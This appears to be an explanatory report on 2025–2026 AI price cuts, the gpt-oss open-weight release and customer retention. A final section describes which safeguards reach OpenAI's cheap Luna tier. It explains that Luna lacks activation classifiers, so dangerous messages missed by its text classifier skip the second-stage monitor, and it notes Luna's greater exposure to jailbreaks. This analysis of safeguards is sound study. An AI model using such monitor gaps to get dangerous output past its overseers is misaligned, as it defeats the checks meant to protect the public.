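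To support its efficiency explanation, OpenAI said that Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs the models, which helped lower serving costs by 20 per cent, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would lower the cost of a token to about 70 per cent of its earlier level (0.8 / 1.15 = 0.70), whereas the price fell to 20 per cent of its earlier level.

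CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* reports that OpenAI credited efficiency with only part of the price reduction. The rest probably came out of Luna's margin. OpenAI also referred to years of earlier improvements, but those were already in place when it set the launch price. It may have made savings on Luna that it didn't publish, but costs alone don't seem to explain why it cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, Terra's by 20 per cent and Sol's not at all. OpenAI made the largest cut where customers had the most alternatives.

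Many commentators thought the cut was aimed at Chinese competitors. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash the next day, and the investor Michael Burry wrote that OpenAI had been "slashing and burning its prices to prepare for this", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Explains Why It's Slashing AI Prices*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, Chinese price pressure likely played a role. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes the US labs as fighting to keep customers who were switching to Chinese models.

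The one-day gap is weak evidence that DeepSeek's prices caused OpenAI's cut. DeepSeek had sold V4 Flash at $0.14 and $0.28 since April, and in May it cut the price of its larger V4-Pro by 75 per cent, to at most $0.87 for output, as Techzine's *DeepSeek puts downward pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pricing* reports. OpenAI knew this when it launched Luna at $1 and $6. If DeepSeek's prices were the reason for the cut, OpenAI either misjudged them at first or changed its mind within three weeks.

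Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) mentions pressure in those weeks from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but also from Google's three new Gemini Flash models and a low-priced model from Meta. Another US company, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also released its most capable model, Grok 4.5, around then at the price OpenAI had originally set for its own smallest model, Luna, which would have been reason enough for a cut.

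A chart OpenAI published with the cut is better evidence that it had DeepSeek in mind. The chart plots the quality of models against their cost per task, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on it at the old price. The Straits Times' *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* reports what OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told an investor conference in September. She said Luna was cheaper than GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when customers ran both through a cloud provider. She was comparing the models after the cut and didn't say GLM had prompted it, but her remarks make it clear that OpenAI now sells Luna as an alternative to Chinese open models.

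OpenAI probably aimed Luna at both Anthropic and Chinese developers. Altman's post and the text of OpenAI's announcement, which compares Luna's cost with Fable 5's, are about Anthropic, while the chart and Friar's comparison are about Chinese developers.

### September and October 2026

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, one level below its most expensive model, at 20 per cent less than Opus 5. About an hour later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at roughly half the price of the versions before them. OpenAI could have changed its prices in response to Anthropic's release, though an hour is too short to prepare a model. Both labs said they were passing on savings from more efficient systems, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Fortune that the two were in a price war that would make it harder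 for them to profit from AI.

DeepSeek was a likelier target of the Luna price cut this time than Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Luna already cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, so OpenAI didn't need to go lower to beat it on price. But Luna had cost more than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash does off-peak. The cut took Luna from $0.20 to $0.10 for input and from $1.20 to $0.50 for output, which makes it slightly cheaper than V4.1 Flash on both, except on cached input. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek charges about twice as much for output on V4.1 Flash as it did on V4 Flash in April. Huxiu describes the release as OpenAI's advance into DeepSeek's home territory, but rates V4.1 Flash as clearly the more capable model overall.

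OpenAI's own explanation is more convincing here than in July, because the company cut the prices of Sol and Luna by about the same percentage, as one would expect if it were passing on a general saving. The prices therefore fit either explanation, or both.

Haiku 5.5 came out on 7 October, fifteen days after GPT-6 Luna and at the same price for short prompts. Two companies with different models and hardware are unlikely to set the same input and output prices based on their costs alone. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's launch benchmarks, which compare the model with two other Claude models and only one from another company, GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic had also kept Haiku at $1 and $5 throughout the spring and summer of 2026, while DeepSeek was selling V4 Flash for a small fraction of that.

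All this suggests that Haiku's new price was a response to OpenAI. The new model must have been in development long before Luna's September price was public, but Anthropic could set the price at the last moment. DeepSeek may still have influenced Haiku's price indirectly, since OpenAI may have chosen Luna's price to undercut DeepSeek, and Anthropic then matched Luna.

### How far up the range did the cuts go?

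OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week with GPT-6.1 Sol, priced at $2 and $10, a fifth of Astra's price at the time. Gulf News calls the release an escalation of the price war with Anthropic and says both companies are considering a stock-market listing. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in second-quarter revenue, with $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion. OpenAI therefore had far more revenue to win from Anthropic's customers than from people using free Chinese models. A listing is a less certain motive, since low prices can raise usage but also strain a company's finances.

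Prices for the most expensive models fell next, in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI made the same cut eight days later when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Chinese prices do not explain these cuts well. Alibaba's top model, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 and $4.50, and a customer who chooses mainly on price is unlikely to return to Astra for a 20 per cent discount.

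The cheapest models had the deepest price cuts. Between early July and late November, input prices fell by 90 per cent for the cheap tier at both OpenAI and Anthropic, by 60 per cent for Sol and by 20 per cent for the top models. Competition from low-cost rivals would produce this pattern, because their models can replace a cheap tier more easily than a flagship. But such competition evidently doesn't force every frontier lab to cut. Google faces the same Chinese competitors and has been raising prices, and on 1 December it will double the introductory prices of its larger Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon models, to $4 and $20. The closest price matches of the autumn were between OpenAI and Anthropic.

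## Why did OpenAI publish gpt-oss, and who uses it?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They became the most downloaded open models in their size classes. But developers still build far more on Qwen, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor.

### The two models

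The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one has 21 billion. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, so they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion parameters per token, respectively. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

The models fit because OpenAI compressed the weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for published weights, the larger model would take up 234 gigabytes (117 billion parameters × 2 bytes). OpenAI stores most of the weights at about four bits each, which reduces the total to roughly 60 gigabytes.

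Both models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell a work without paying a fee. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a usage policy.

OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on core reasoning tests and that gpt-oss-20b performed about as well as o3-mini. o4-mini was only four months old, so OpenAI was giving away a model close to its newest small reasoning model. The match was weaker in programming. OpenAI wrote that the larger model matched or exceeded o4-mini on Codeforces, a set of competition problems, but The Decoder gives ratings of 2622 for gpt-oss-120b and 2719 for o4-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, the open models scored 60 and 62 per cent and o4-mini scored 69 per cent. OpenAI also warned that the open models were more prone to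 making up facts. They handle only text, and OpenAI recommended its hosted models to developers who needed images or built-in tools.

OpenAI released gpt-oss later than planned. Altman announced an open-weight model at the end of March 2025, postponed it in June, and postponed it again in July to allow more safety tests. Goldman (2025) called it "long-awaited" on launch day in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

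### OpenAI's reasons

Altman had signalled a change on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1. When a Reddit user asked him about releasing model weights, he replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Willison (2025) reproduced the full reply, in which Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the shock of DeepSeek's success.

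Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) that spring thought DeepSeek was only part of the explanation. Business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping all its models closed. DeepSeek probably made both problems more urgent, because it gave those customers a capable open model to switch to.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI presents open models as a complement to hosted ones, for organisations that want to run and customise AI on their own machines. Before the launch, OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake on uses such as keeping sensitive data on their own premises. The announcement also mentions smaller organisations and emerging markets that cannot afford proprietary models, and researchers who want to study a model's unedited chain of thought. OpenAI gives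 a political reason too, which is that open models made in the United States help to spread "democratic AI rails". The announcement does not name DeepSeek or Qwen.

Some evidence suggests that open and closed models complement each other. In a survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData of developers adding AI features to their applications, half used both kinds of model, 29 per cent used only open ones and 21 per cent used only closed ones, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). This fits the hybrid use that seemed to be OpenAI's most promising return, but these developers may be combining other companies' models, such as Qwen and Claude.

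The case for running a model locally became stronger after OpenAI released gpt-oss. On 12 June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut out every user without warning, including companies that relied on the model, @IT reports. A company running gpt-oss on its own servers would not have faced this risk.

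OpenAI's hope that developers would build on American models has fared worse. In the first seven months of 2026, US organisations based most of their open models above 100 billion parameters on Chinese ones, which they fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular hardware. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* attributes this finding to a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files.

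### Downloads

Developers had downloaded gpt-oss-20b 68.3 million times and gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times from Hugging Face by 23 May 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which is part of a project that argues for more investment in American open models. Downloads of the larger model rose from about 124,000 a day between its third and sixth months to about 147,000 a day from then until late May.

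Qwen as a whole is far ahead in downloads. Its cumulative total rose from 325 million in September 2025 to 942 million in March 2026, a gain of 617 million. OpenAI had reached 79 million by the spring, and DeepSeek had added 118 million since July 2025.

Much of Qwen's lead comes from very small models, a market OpenAI did not enter. The table shows each developer's most downloaded model in each size class, in millions of downloads up to 23 May 2026. A dash means the developer had no model in the top ten.

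| Parameters | OpenAI | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | – | Qwen3-0.6B: 108 | – |
| 1–5 billion | – | Qwen3-VL-2B: 206.8 | – |
| 7–9 billion | – | Qwen2.5-7B: 133.8 | – |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b: 68.3 | Qwen2.5-14B: 37.6 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 24.7 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b: 37.8 | Qwen3-235B: 4.4 | – |
| Over 250 billion | – | Qwen3.5-397B: 3.8 | DeepSeek-R1: 24.8 |

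Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads, about 20 times that benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2's downloads after 90 days were 0.59 times its benchmark.

The size classes make gpt-oss-120b look stronger than it is, though. Its four-bit weights let it fit on the same chip as Qwen3-32B, which takes up about 65 gigabytes at 16 bits. Qwen3-32B came out three months earlier and had nearly as many downloads, at 34.1 million. For a company with one such chip, the two were probably close competitors.

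None of these numbers counts people. Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests certain model files, so an automated test that fetches the model after every change to a program adds a download each time. These tests inflate the figures most for small models, which developers often use in testing. Some file formats also cause double counting, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains.

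Other uses barely show up in download counts. The payments company Stripe handles 50 million requests a day with open models it runs itself, according to @IT, and one download of a model could be enough for all of them. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. The figures are therefore most useful for comparing models of similar size, and they don't show whether a gpt-oss user would otherwise have chosen Qwen or paid OpenAI.

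The most widely quoted Qwen figure, Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads, is even harder to interpret. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* treats it as the total for six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, describes it as the cumulative total across all platforms and gives 2.045 billion for Hugging Face alone in 2026. The second account is more plausible because it explains why Alibaba's number is higher than Hugging Face's. Lambert and Brand's figures are lower partly because they cover only about 1,500 language models.

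### Derivatives and hosting

A derivative is a new model made from a published one, usually by training it further or compressing it. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivative counts are better evidence that developers have committed to a model family. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its summer report, compared with 82,506 for Google's models and about 58,000 for Meta's. Qwen had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

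OpenAI's models do much worse by this measure. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen accounted for 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026. They name Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek as the main developers behind the rest, so gpt-oss is a minor source at best. One likely reason is that OpenAI published only the finished reasoning models and did not release the base models, which are easier to train for a new purpose. Qwen also comes in many small sizes that cost little to retrain. Most people who download gpt-oss probably run it without retraining it.

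Cloud companies made gpt-oss easy to use from the first day. OpenAI's partners included Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS, Databricks and Cloudflare, while OpenAI did not offer the models through its own paid service. IBM added gpt-oss-120b to watsonx.ai, its platform for business customers, and suggested uses in healthcare, finance and law. Ruiz and Patel's *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* lists it alongside models from Meta, Mistral and IBM itself, so customers who start with gpt-oss there can easily switch to a competitor's model.

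A catalogue listing is weak evidence that people use a model, and businesses seem to have trouble turning trials of open models into finished products. In the Mozilla survey, 51 per cent of teams using open models had put their application into regular service, compared with 63 per cent of teams using closed ones. The gap was wider at large companies, at 57 per cent compared with 73 per cent. Mozilla blames a lack of operating tools and trust, though developers who had given up on open models also complained more often of poor performance.

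### Has OpenAI published a successor?

OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. Its list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 contains no open-weight model. For the months before that, Hugging Face's summer report lists the main original US models above 100 billion parameters, all of them from Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab or Arcee AI. A smaller release in the first half of 2026 could be missing from both lists, but people would very likely have noticed it. OpenAI did publish gpt-oss-safeguard, but that is a specialised safety classifier built on the gpt-oss models.

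Leading open models now match the scores of the best closed ones after two to five months, according to 凤凰网科技, and most of the popular open models are Chinese. At the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* cited the strength of gpt-oss as a sign that the United States could have the smartest open models again that year, but OpenAI has done nothing since to bring that about.

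OpenAI's price cuts have also given customers less reason to choose gpt-oss. Since September, GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, has cost less than gpt-oss did on a hosted service in May. Unless hosts have lowered their prices too, gpt-oss no longer saves cloud customers money, and its remaining advantages are privacy, control and the freedom to modify it. A stronger open model would renew the competition with Luna, which may be why OpenAI has not released one.

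### What do other labs publish?

Google has published its Gemma models since 2024 while keeping the more capable Gemini models closed. It presented Gemma as a way to help developers and researchers, and offered new cloud customers credits to run it. Like Alibaba, Google can therefore earn money from hosting its own open models. Developers downloaded Google's open models 418 million times and Meta's 227 million times in 2026 up to August, according to Fortune (2026).

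Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that publishing the Llama models would protect Meta from depending on a competitor's closed platform, and that Meta's business was not selling access to models. In April 2026, Meta nevertheless kept Muse Spark, the first model in its next family, closed. In August it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models. Business Standard interprets the new releases from Meta and Nvidia as a response to Qwen's growth. Nvidia has a simpler motive because it sells the chips these models run on.

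Elon Musk's xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024, a few weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, including its commitment to openness. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after Grok 4 had replaced it. Publishing an outdated model costs xAI little revenue and supports Musk's criticism of OpenAI, but it doesn't give developers much reason to leave Qwen.

Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. Its safety policy treats the theft of weights as a serious danger because a thief could remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights would give everyone the same opportunity. Keeping them private also protects Anthropic's income from selling access. Without an open model, Anthropic has only Haiku to offer price-sensitive customers.

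## Do cheap tiers and open releases keep users?

No lab has published how many customers its cheap tier kept from leaving, so outside researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence. Most of it comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. In 2025 most of the spending there stayed with closed models, even when a cheaper open model scored better. The labs' cheap models seemed to attract mostly new work. Open models have since gained a lot of ground there.

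### What counts as retention

A cheap tier retains a customer if that customer still buys from the lab and would have left without the cheap tier. Suppose a lab has 1,000 customers when it launches a cheap tier, and 900 of them are still there a year later. If 880 would have stayed anyway, the cheap tier retained 20. In general, the number retained is

N × (share who stay with the cheap tier − share who would have stayed without it),

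where N is the number of customers at the start. This is the s in the break-even condition. The lab can read the 900 from its records, but somebody has to estimate the 880, because the lab can't run the same year twice.

For an open-weight release, keeping a user has to mean that the customer still pays for the lab's hosted models. A company that ends its OpenAI contract and runs gpt-oss on its own machines still uses an OpenAI model, but it no longer pays OpenAI.

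A lab's market share can fall even if it keeps all its customers. Suppose they use 50 of the 100 tokens in a market. If their usage stays the same while newcomers send another 100 tokens to rivals, the lab's share falls to 25 per cent. Token counts can also hide departures, because one customer who starts running coding agents can replace the usage of many small customers who leave. Download counts, like those for gpt-oss, don't identify customers.

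Cohort retention, the share of a month's new users who still use the model some months later, comes closer to measuring whether a cheap model keeps users. But a customer who moves up from Luna to Sol counts as lost even though they stay with OpenAI, and the figure doesn't measure how many customers would have left without Luna.

### OpenRouter's traffic

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They could see which model handled each request and how many tokens it used, but not the text.

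One study found that Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13 per cent over the year, about the same as open models from elsewhere, while closed models had around 70 per cent. The gains after major open releases lasted beyond the launch weeks. According to the study, this suggests that developers were using the models in real products.

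gpt-oss did fairly well. It processed 1.65 trillion tokens in under four months, compared with 5.59 trillion for all Qwen models in 13 months, so both averaged about 0.43 trillion a month. (Traffic was growing, which favours the newer model.) In programming, Chinese models had provided most of the open-model use in mid-2025, but late in the year gpt-oss and other non-Chinese models took more than half of it. This is the best sign that gpt-oss competed with Qwen for developers. It doesn't prove that Qwen lost any, because open-model coding was growing overall.

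A lower price for Luna would not win over people who use open models for roleplay, such as interactive fiction and character chat. Roleplay made up about half of all open-model tokens, and Aubakirova and colleagues think users choose open models for it partly because they have fewer content filters. Among Chinese open models, roleplay made up only about a third of tokens, and programming and technology made up 39 per cent, so a cheap tier could compete for more of their traffic.

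The study's cohort analysis found that some early users of a model stayed far longer than people who arrived later. The authors call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. They argue that a model keeps the users whose needs it fits early on. If they are right, a lab keeps customers by being early with a model that does their job well, and matching DeepSeek's price a year later does little to attract customers who have settled elsewhere.

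Open models have become much more popular since then. The investor Tunguz (2025) put their share of OpenRouter tokens at 22 to 25 per cent for most of the year, with a brief peak of 35 per cent. Tunguz (2026) reported a snapshot of 69.1 per cent, which covers only traffic from named models. He notes that use surges after launches, when developers test new models. His post first appeared on 2 June and was last edited on 31 August, so the snapshot may predate OpenAI's July price cut. Even so, the cheap tiers on sale in early 2026 evidently didn't stop a large shift towards open models among these developers.

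### Why did most users pay more?

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied daily prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models accounted for about 21 per cent of tokens but only 4 per cent of revenue. Weighted by usage, they cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90 per cent as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

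Nagle and Yue then compared models while holding price and test scores constant. Open models had 63 to 88 per cent less usage than similar closed ones, depending on which tests and controls the comparison included. This is a correlation, and it loses statistical significance in some versions. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had orders of magnitude more use than Qwen 235B, even though it scored lower on GPQA (67 per cent versus 75 per cent) and cost more per million input tokens ($2 versus $0.18).

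Some of the customers who stayed were using cheap tiers, including GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini Flash. Each of these popular closed models had an open alternative that was cheaper and scored higher on tests. Many of these customers would probably have stayed at a slightly higher price too, so a lab that cuts the price of its cheap tier gives much of the discount to customers it wasn't about to lose.

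The paper lists ten possible reasons why customers stay with closed models, but can't separate their effects. Tests may miss qualities that matter in practice, such as reliability. Companies may have tuned their prompts to one model, or want an established supplier they can hold liable. Others may not know about the alternatives, or may misunderstand them. For example, Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign operatives could intercept queries to a foreign-trained model even if the organisations ran it on their own servers.

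Some of these reasons for staying last longer than others. Customers with carefully tuned prompts stay until the savings from switching exceed the cost of redoing the prompts. Customers who don't know about cheaper models can find out as soon as an engineer tries one. The growth of open models on OpenRouter in 2026 suggests that at least some of the loyalty was temporary, though the open models also improved.

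Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. The difference was 1.0 to 3.5 per cent of OpenRouter's total revenue. Open models earned about 4.2 per cent of that revenue, so their users would have paid roughly 25 to 85 per cent more. Closed models such as Gemini Flash-Lite were therefore only somewhat more expensive, yet these users still chose open models. A price cut as large as the one OpenAI made to Luna in July 2026 would have more than closed that gap.

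### How strongly do customers respond to prices?

Demirer and colleagues report a price elasticity of −1.11, meaning that usage rises by a slightly larger percentage than the price falls. The figure comes from a narrow comparison of companies that host the same open model on OpenRouter, based on how each host's daily traffic changed with its price.

Switching should be easiest in this situation, because the model is identical and customers don't need to test it again. OpenRouter also sends requests to cheaper hosts by default, so some of the response to price comes from its software rather than customers' decisions. The market as a whole responds less, since much of what one host gains comes from the others. Luna has no identical substitute, so its short-run elasticity is probably also below 1.11.

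The difference matters a lot for a cut of 80 per cent. If the elasticity were 1.11 and held for such a large change, usage would rise sixfold and revenue by 19 per cent:

0.2^(−1.11) ≈ 5.97, and 5.97 × 0.2 ≈ 1.19.

With a hypothetical elasticity of 0.5, usage would rise to 2.2 times its old level and revenue would fall by 55 per cent. Tunguz also infers weak price elasticity from OpenRouter's data, because closed models kept most of the traffic in 2025 even though he estimated that open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper. None of these estimates measures retention directly, because extra tokens can come from customers who would otherwise have left, customers who moved to a cheaper model, or new work.

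### Downshifting or new work?

The best evidence on downshifting comes from product launches. Demirer and colleagues tracked OpenRouter usage for 20 days before and after several releases and compared each new model with the five most popular models at the time.

| New model | Position | What happened to other popular models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Among the most capable | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as much use as the new model gained; other labs' models barely changed |
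| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | Cheap and fast | No clear losses; total use grew along with the new model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Cheap and fast | Few if any visible losses |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Cheap, and free in some coding apps | No change in their trends |

The expensive Claude model mainly replaced its own predecessor, while the cheap models brought in new use. This is good news for a lab worried about downshifting. But Gemini Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 didn't visibly take use from DeepSeek either, which counts against the idea that cheap models win customers back from low-cost rivals. In this evidence, the numbers of saved customers (s) and downshifters (k) both look small. A cheap tier can still be profitable in that case, because the lab earns its margin on the new work.

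Market share is also a poor measure of retention, as Grok Code Fast 1 shows. According to Demirer and colleagues, open models' share on OpenRouter rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December as xAI's closed models became popular. Much of this decline probably came from growth in total use, not from users abandoning open models.

The launch comparisons could miss slow changes, since a company may need months to test a cheap model before it moves work from a flagship. They could also miss customers leaving a flagship outside the five most popular models, and other events around a launch could hide a loss.

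OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. If many of them had moved from flagships to cheap tiers, this average should have fallen, unless others were moving up at the same time. The median score of the models they used, on an index of test results, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 at the end of the year. Demirer and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version of their study that companies were buying more capable models as prices fell, according to a passage asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

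But a higher score doesn't rule out downshifting. Small models improve quickly, so a company that replaces a year-old flagship with a new Luna may get a better model while paying the lab much less. The drop in average price per token that Vercel reported in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because it reflects both cheaper models and any change in which models customers chose.

Most OpenRouter use didn't depend on the most capable models. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on the same index, but about nine in ten tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Labs therefore had no flagship revenue to lose from much of this work.

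### Who is missing from the data?

OpenRouter handles roughly 0.3 to 1.1 per cent of the market, depending on which of Nagle and Yue's three measures is used. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and they chose a service designed to make switching easy. Large companies often buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider. OpenRouter also charges a 5.5 per cent fee on credits, which gives a growing customer a reason to sign a contract with the lab itself. A customer that did so would appear in OpenRouter's data to have left.

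OpenRouter's data also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines and people who use ChatGPT in a browser. It probably overstates how readily business customers leave and how easily a price cut brings them back.

Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that use Microsoft's Azure cloud, which include more established businesses. The share that used a single model in a given month fell from over 75 per cent in mid-2023 to just over 50 per cent two years later. Most companies with several models still put more than 90 per cent of their usage on one. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, companies quickly dropped older popular models. But OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure in that period, so most of those moves will have been from one OpenAI model to another. A company that left for Claude would have had to buy it elsewhere, so the Azure data can't reliably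 show how many companies left OpenAI.

In a mid-2025 survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, 11 per cent said they had switched provider in the past year, 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, and we can't tell from the answers how many of those who stayed would have left if their provider had offered no cheap model. The results suggest that in 2025 most businesses switched much less often than OpenRouter's developers.

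### Two companies that chose Chinese models

Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who also runs the software company 8090, said in October 2025 that it had moved many of its workloads to Kimi K2, a Chinese open model. He said it performed better for them and cost far less than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company's coding tools still used Anthropic's models. (Palihapitiya was an early investor in Groq, the company that hosted Kimi K2 for him.)

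Airbnb divided its work among several suppliers. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the same month that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, but not much in production, because faster and cheaper ones were available.

Both companies could have bought OpenAI's GPT-5 nano for very little, but the low price was evidently not enough to win this work. Nano was probably too weak for it, in which case OpenAI needed a better small model more than a cheaper one. GPT-6 Luna is much closer to what such customers wanted, but OpenAI now has to persuade a company that has rebuilt its product around Qwen to move back.

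### How could a study settle the question?

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna but not Sol, which allows a natural test of whether lower prices keep users. A researcher would need each customer's monthly spending at OpenAI and its rivals, from several months before the cut to about a year after. OpenAI knows which of its models a customer buys but not what the customer spends elsewhere. A payments company such as Ramp can see spending with many suppliers but may not know which models the customer is paying for, so the best study would combine data from both.

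The researcher could then compare customers who process large volumes of simple text with customers whose work is mostly difficult. If the price cut retained anyone, departures to DeepSeek and Qwen should have fallen more in the first group. The comparison would be hard to interpret, however, because DeepSeek released an updated model the day after the cut, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed their prices again in September.

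An experiment would avoid this problem. OpenAI could give its next price cut to a random half of its business customers for six months before extending it to everyone. It would need about 3,800 customers in each half to detect a rise from 88 to 90 per cent in the share who stay, the same difference as in the example of 1,000 customers (at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power). The difference in spending on Sol between the two halves would measure the net effect on flagship revenue, including downshifting.

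A cloud company could randomly recommend either gpt-oss or Qwen to each new customer and record how many in each group later buy OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI can't randomize access itself, because it can't withhold gpt-oss from a random group of people.

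## Which of the flagship's safeguards reach the hosted cheap tier?

Most of the flagship's safeguards reach the cheap tier. OpenAI's cheap tier, Luna, has the same kind of refusal training, the same two-stage monitor and the same account rules as the larger models. It lacks one layer, a set of classifiers that track the model's internal computations while it writes, and OpenAI had apparently not added it when GPT-6 Luna came out in September 2026. Luna refuses openly dangerous requests about as often as Sol, but it is more vulnerable to many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also often does worse when behaving safely takes skill.

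### One rating, two sets of safeguards

OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires any model at that level to have safeguards in place before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the cheaper models need them too. Their safeguards may still differ from the flagship's, because OpenAI says it "tailored" the GPT-5.6 safeguards to each model's capabilities.

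| Safeguard | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topic classifier that reads the text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation classifiers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second-stage monitor that blocks high-risk answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account reviews and bans | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because of the missing layer, Luna can't pause a suspicious answer halfway through, as Sol and Terra can, and the first stage of its two-stage monitor is weaker. In Sol and Terra, that stage has two kinds of detector, and a flag from either sends the message to the model that can block an answer. Luna has only the kind that reads text, so a dangerous message that the text detector misses never reaches the second stage.

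Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text classifier misses 10 per cent of dangerous messages and the activation classifier misses 20 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, Sol's first stage, which uses both, lets through 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, and Luna's, which uses only the text classifier, lets through 10 per cent. Some disguised messages will get past both classifiers, so the real difference is probably smaller.

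OpenAI's published figures don't show how much protection Luna loses as a result. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of high-risk cybersecurity cases, but OpenAI doesn't break these figures down by model.

### How activation classifiers work

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. These numbers encode information the model has extracted from the text so far. An activation classifier is a small program that looks for activation patterns that tend to appear before a harmful answer.

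In the simplest version, researchers collect activations from many harmful and harmless conversations and train the classifier to give each number a weight. The classifier then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

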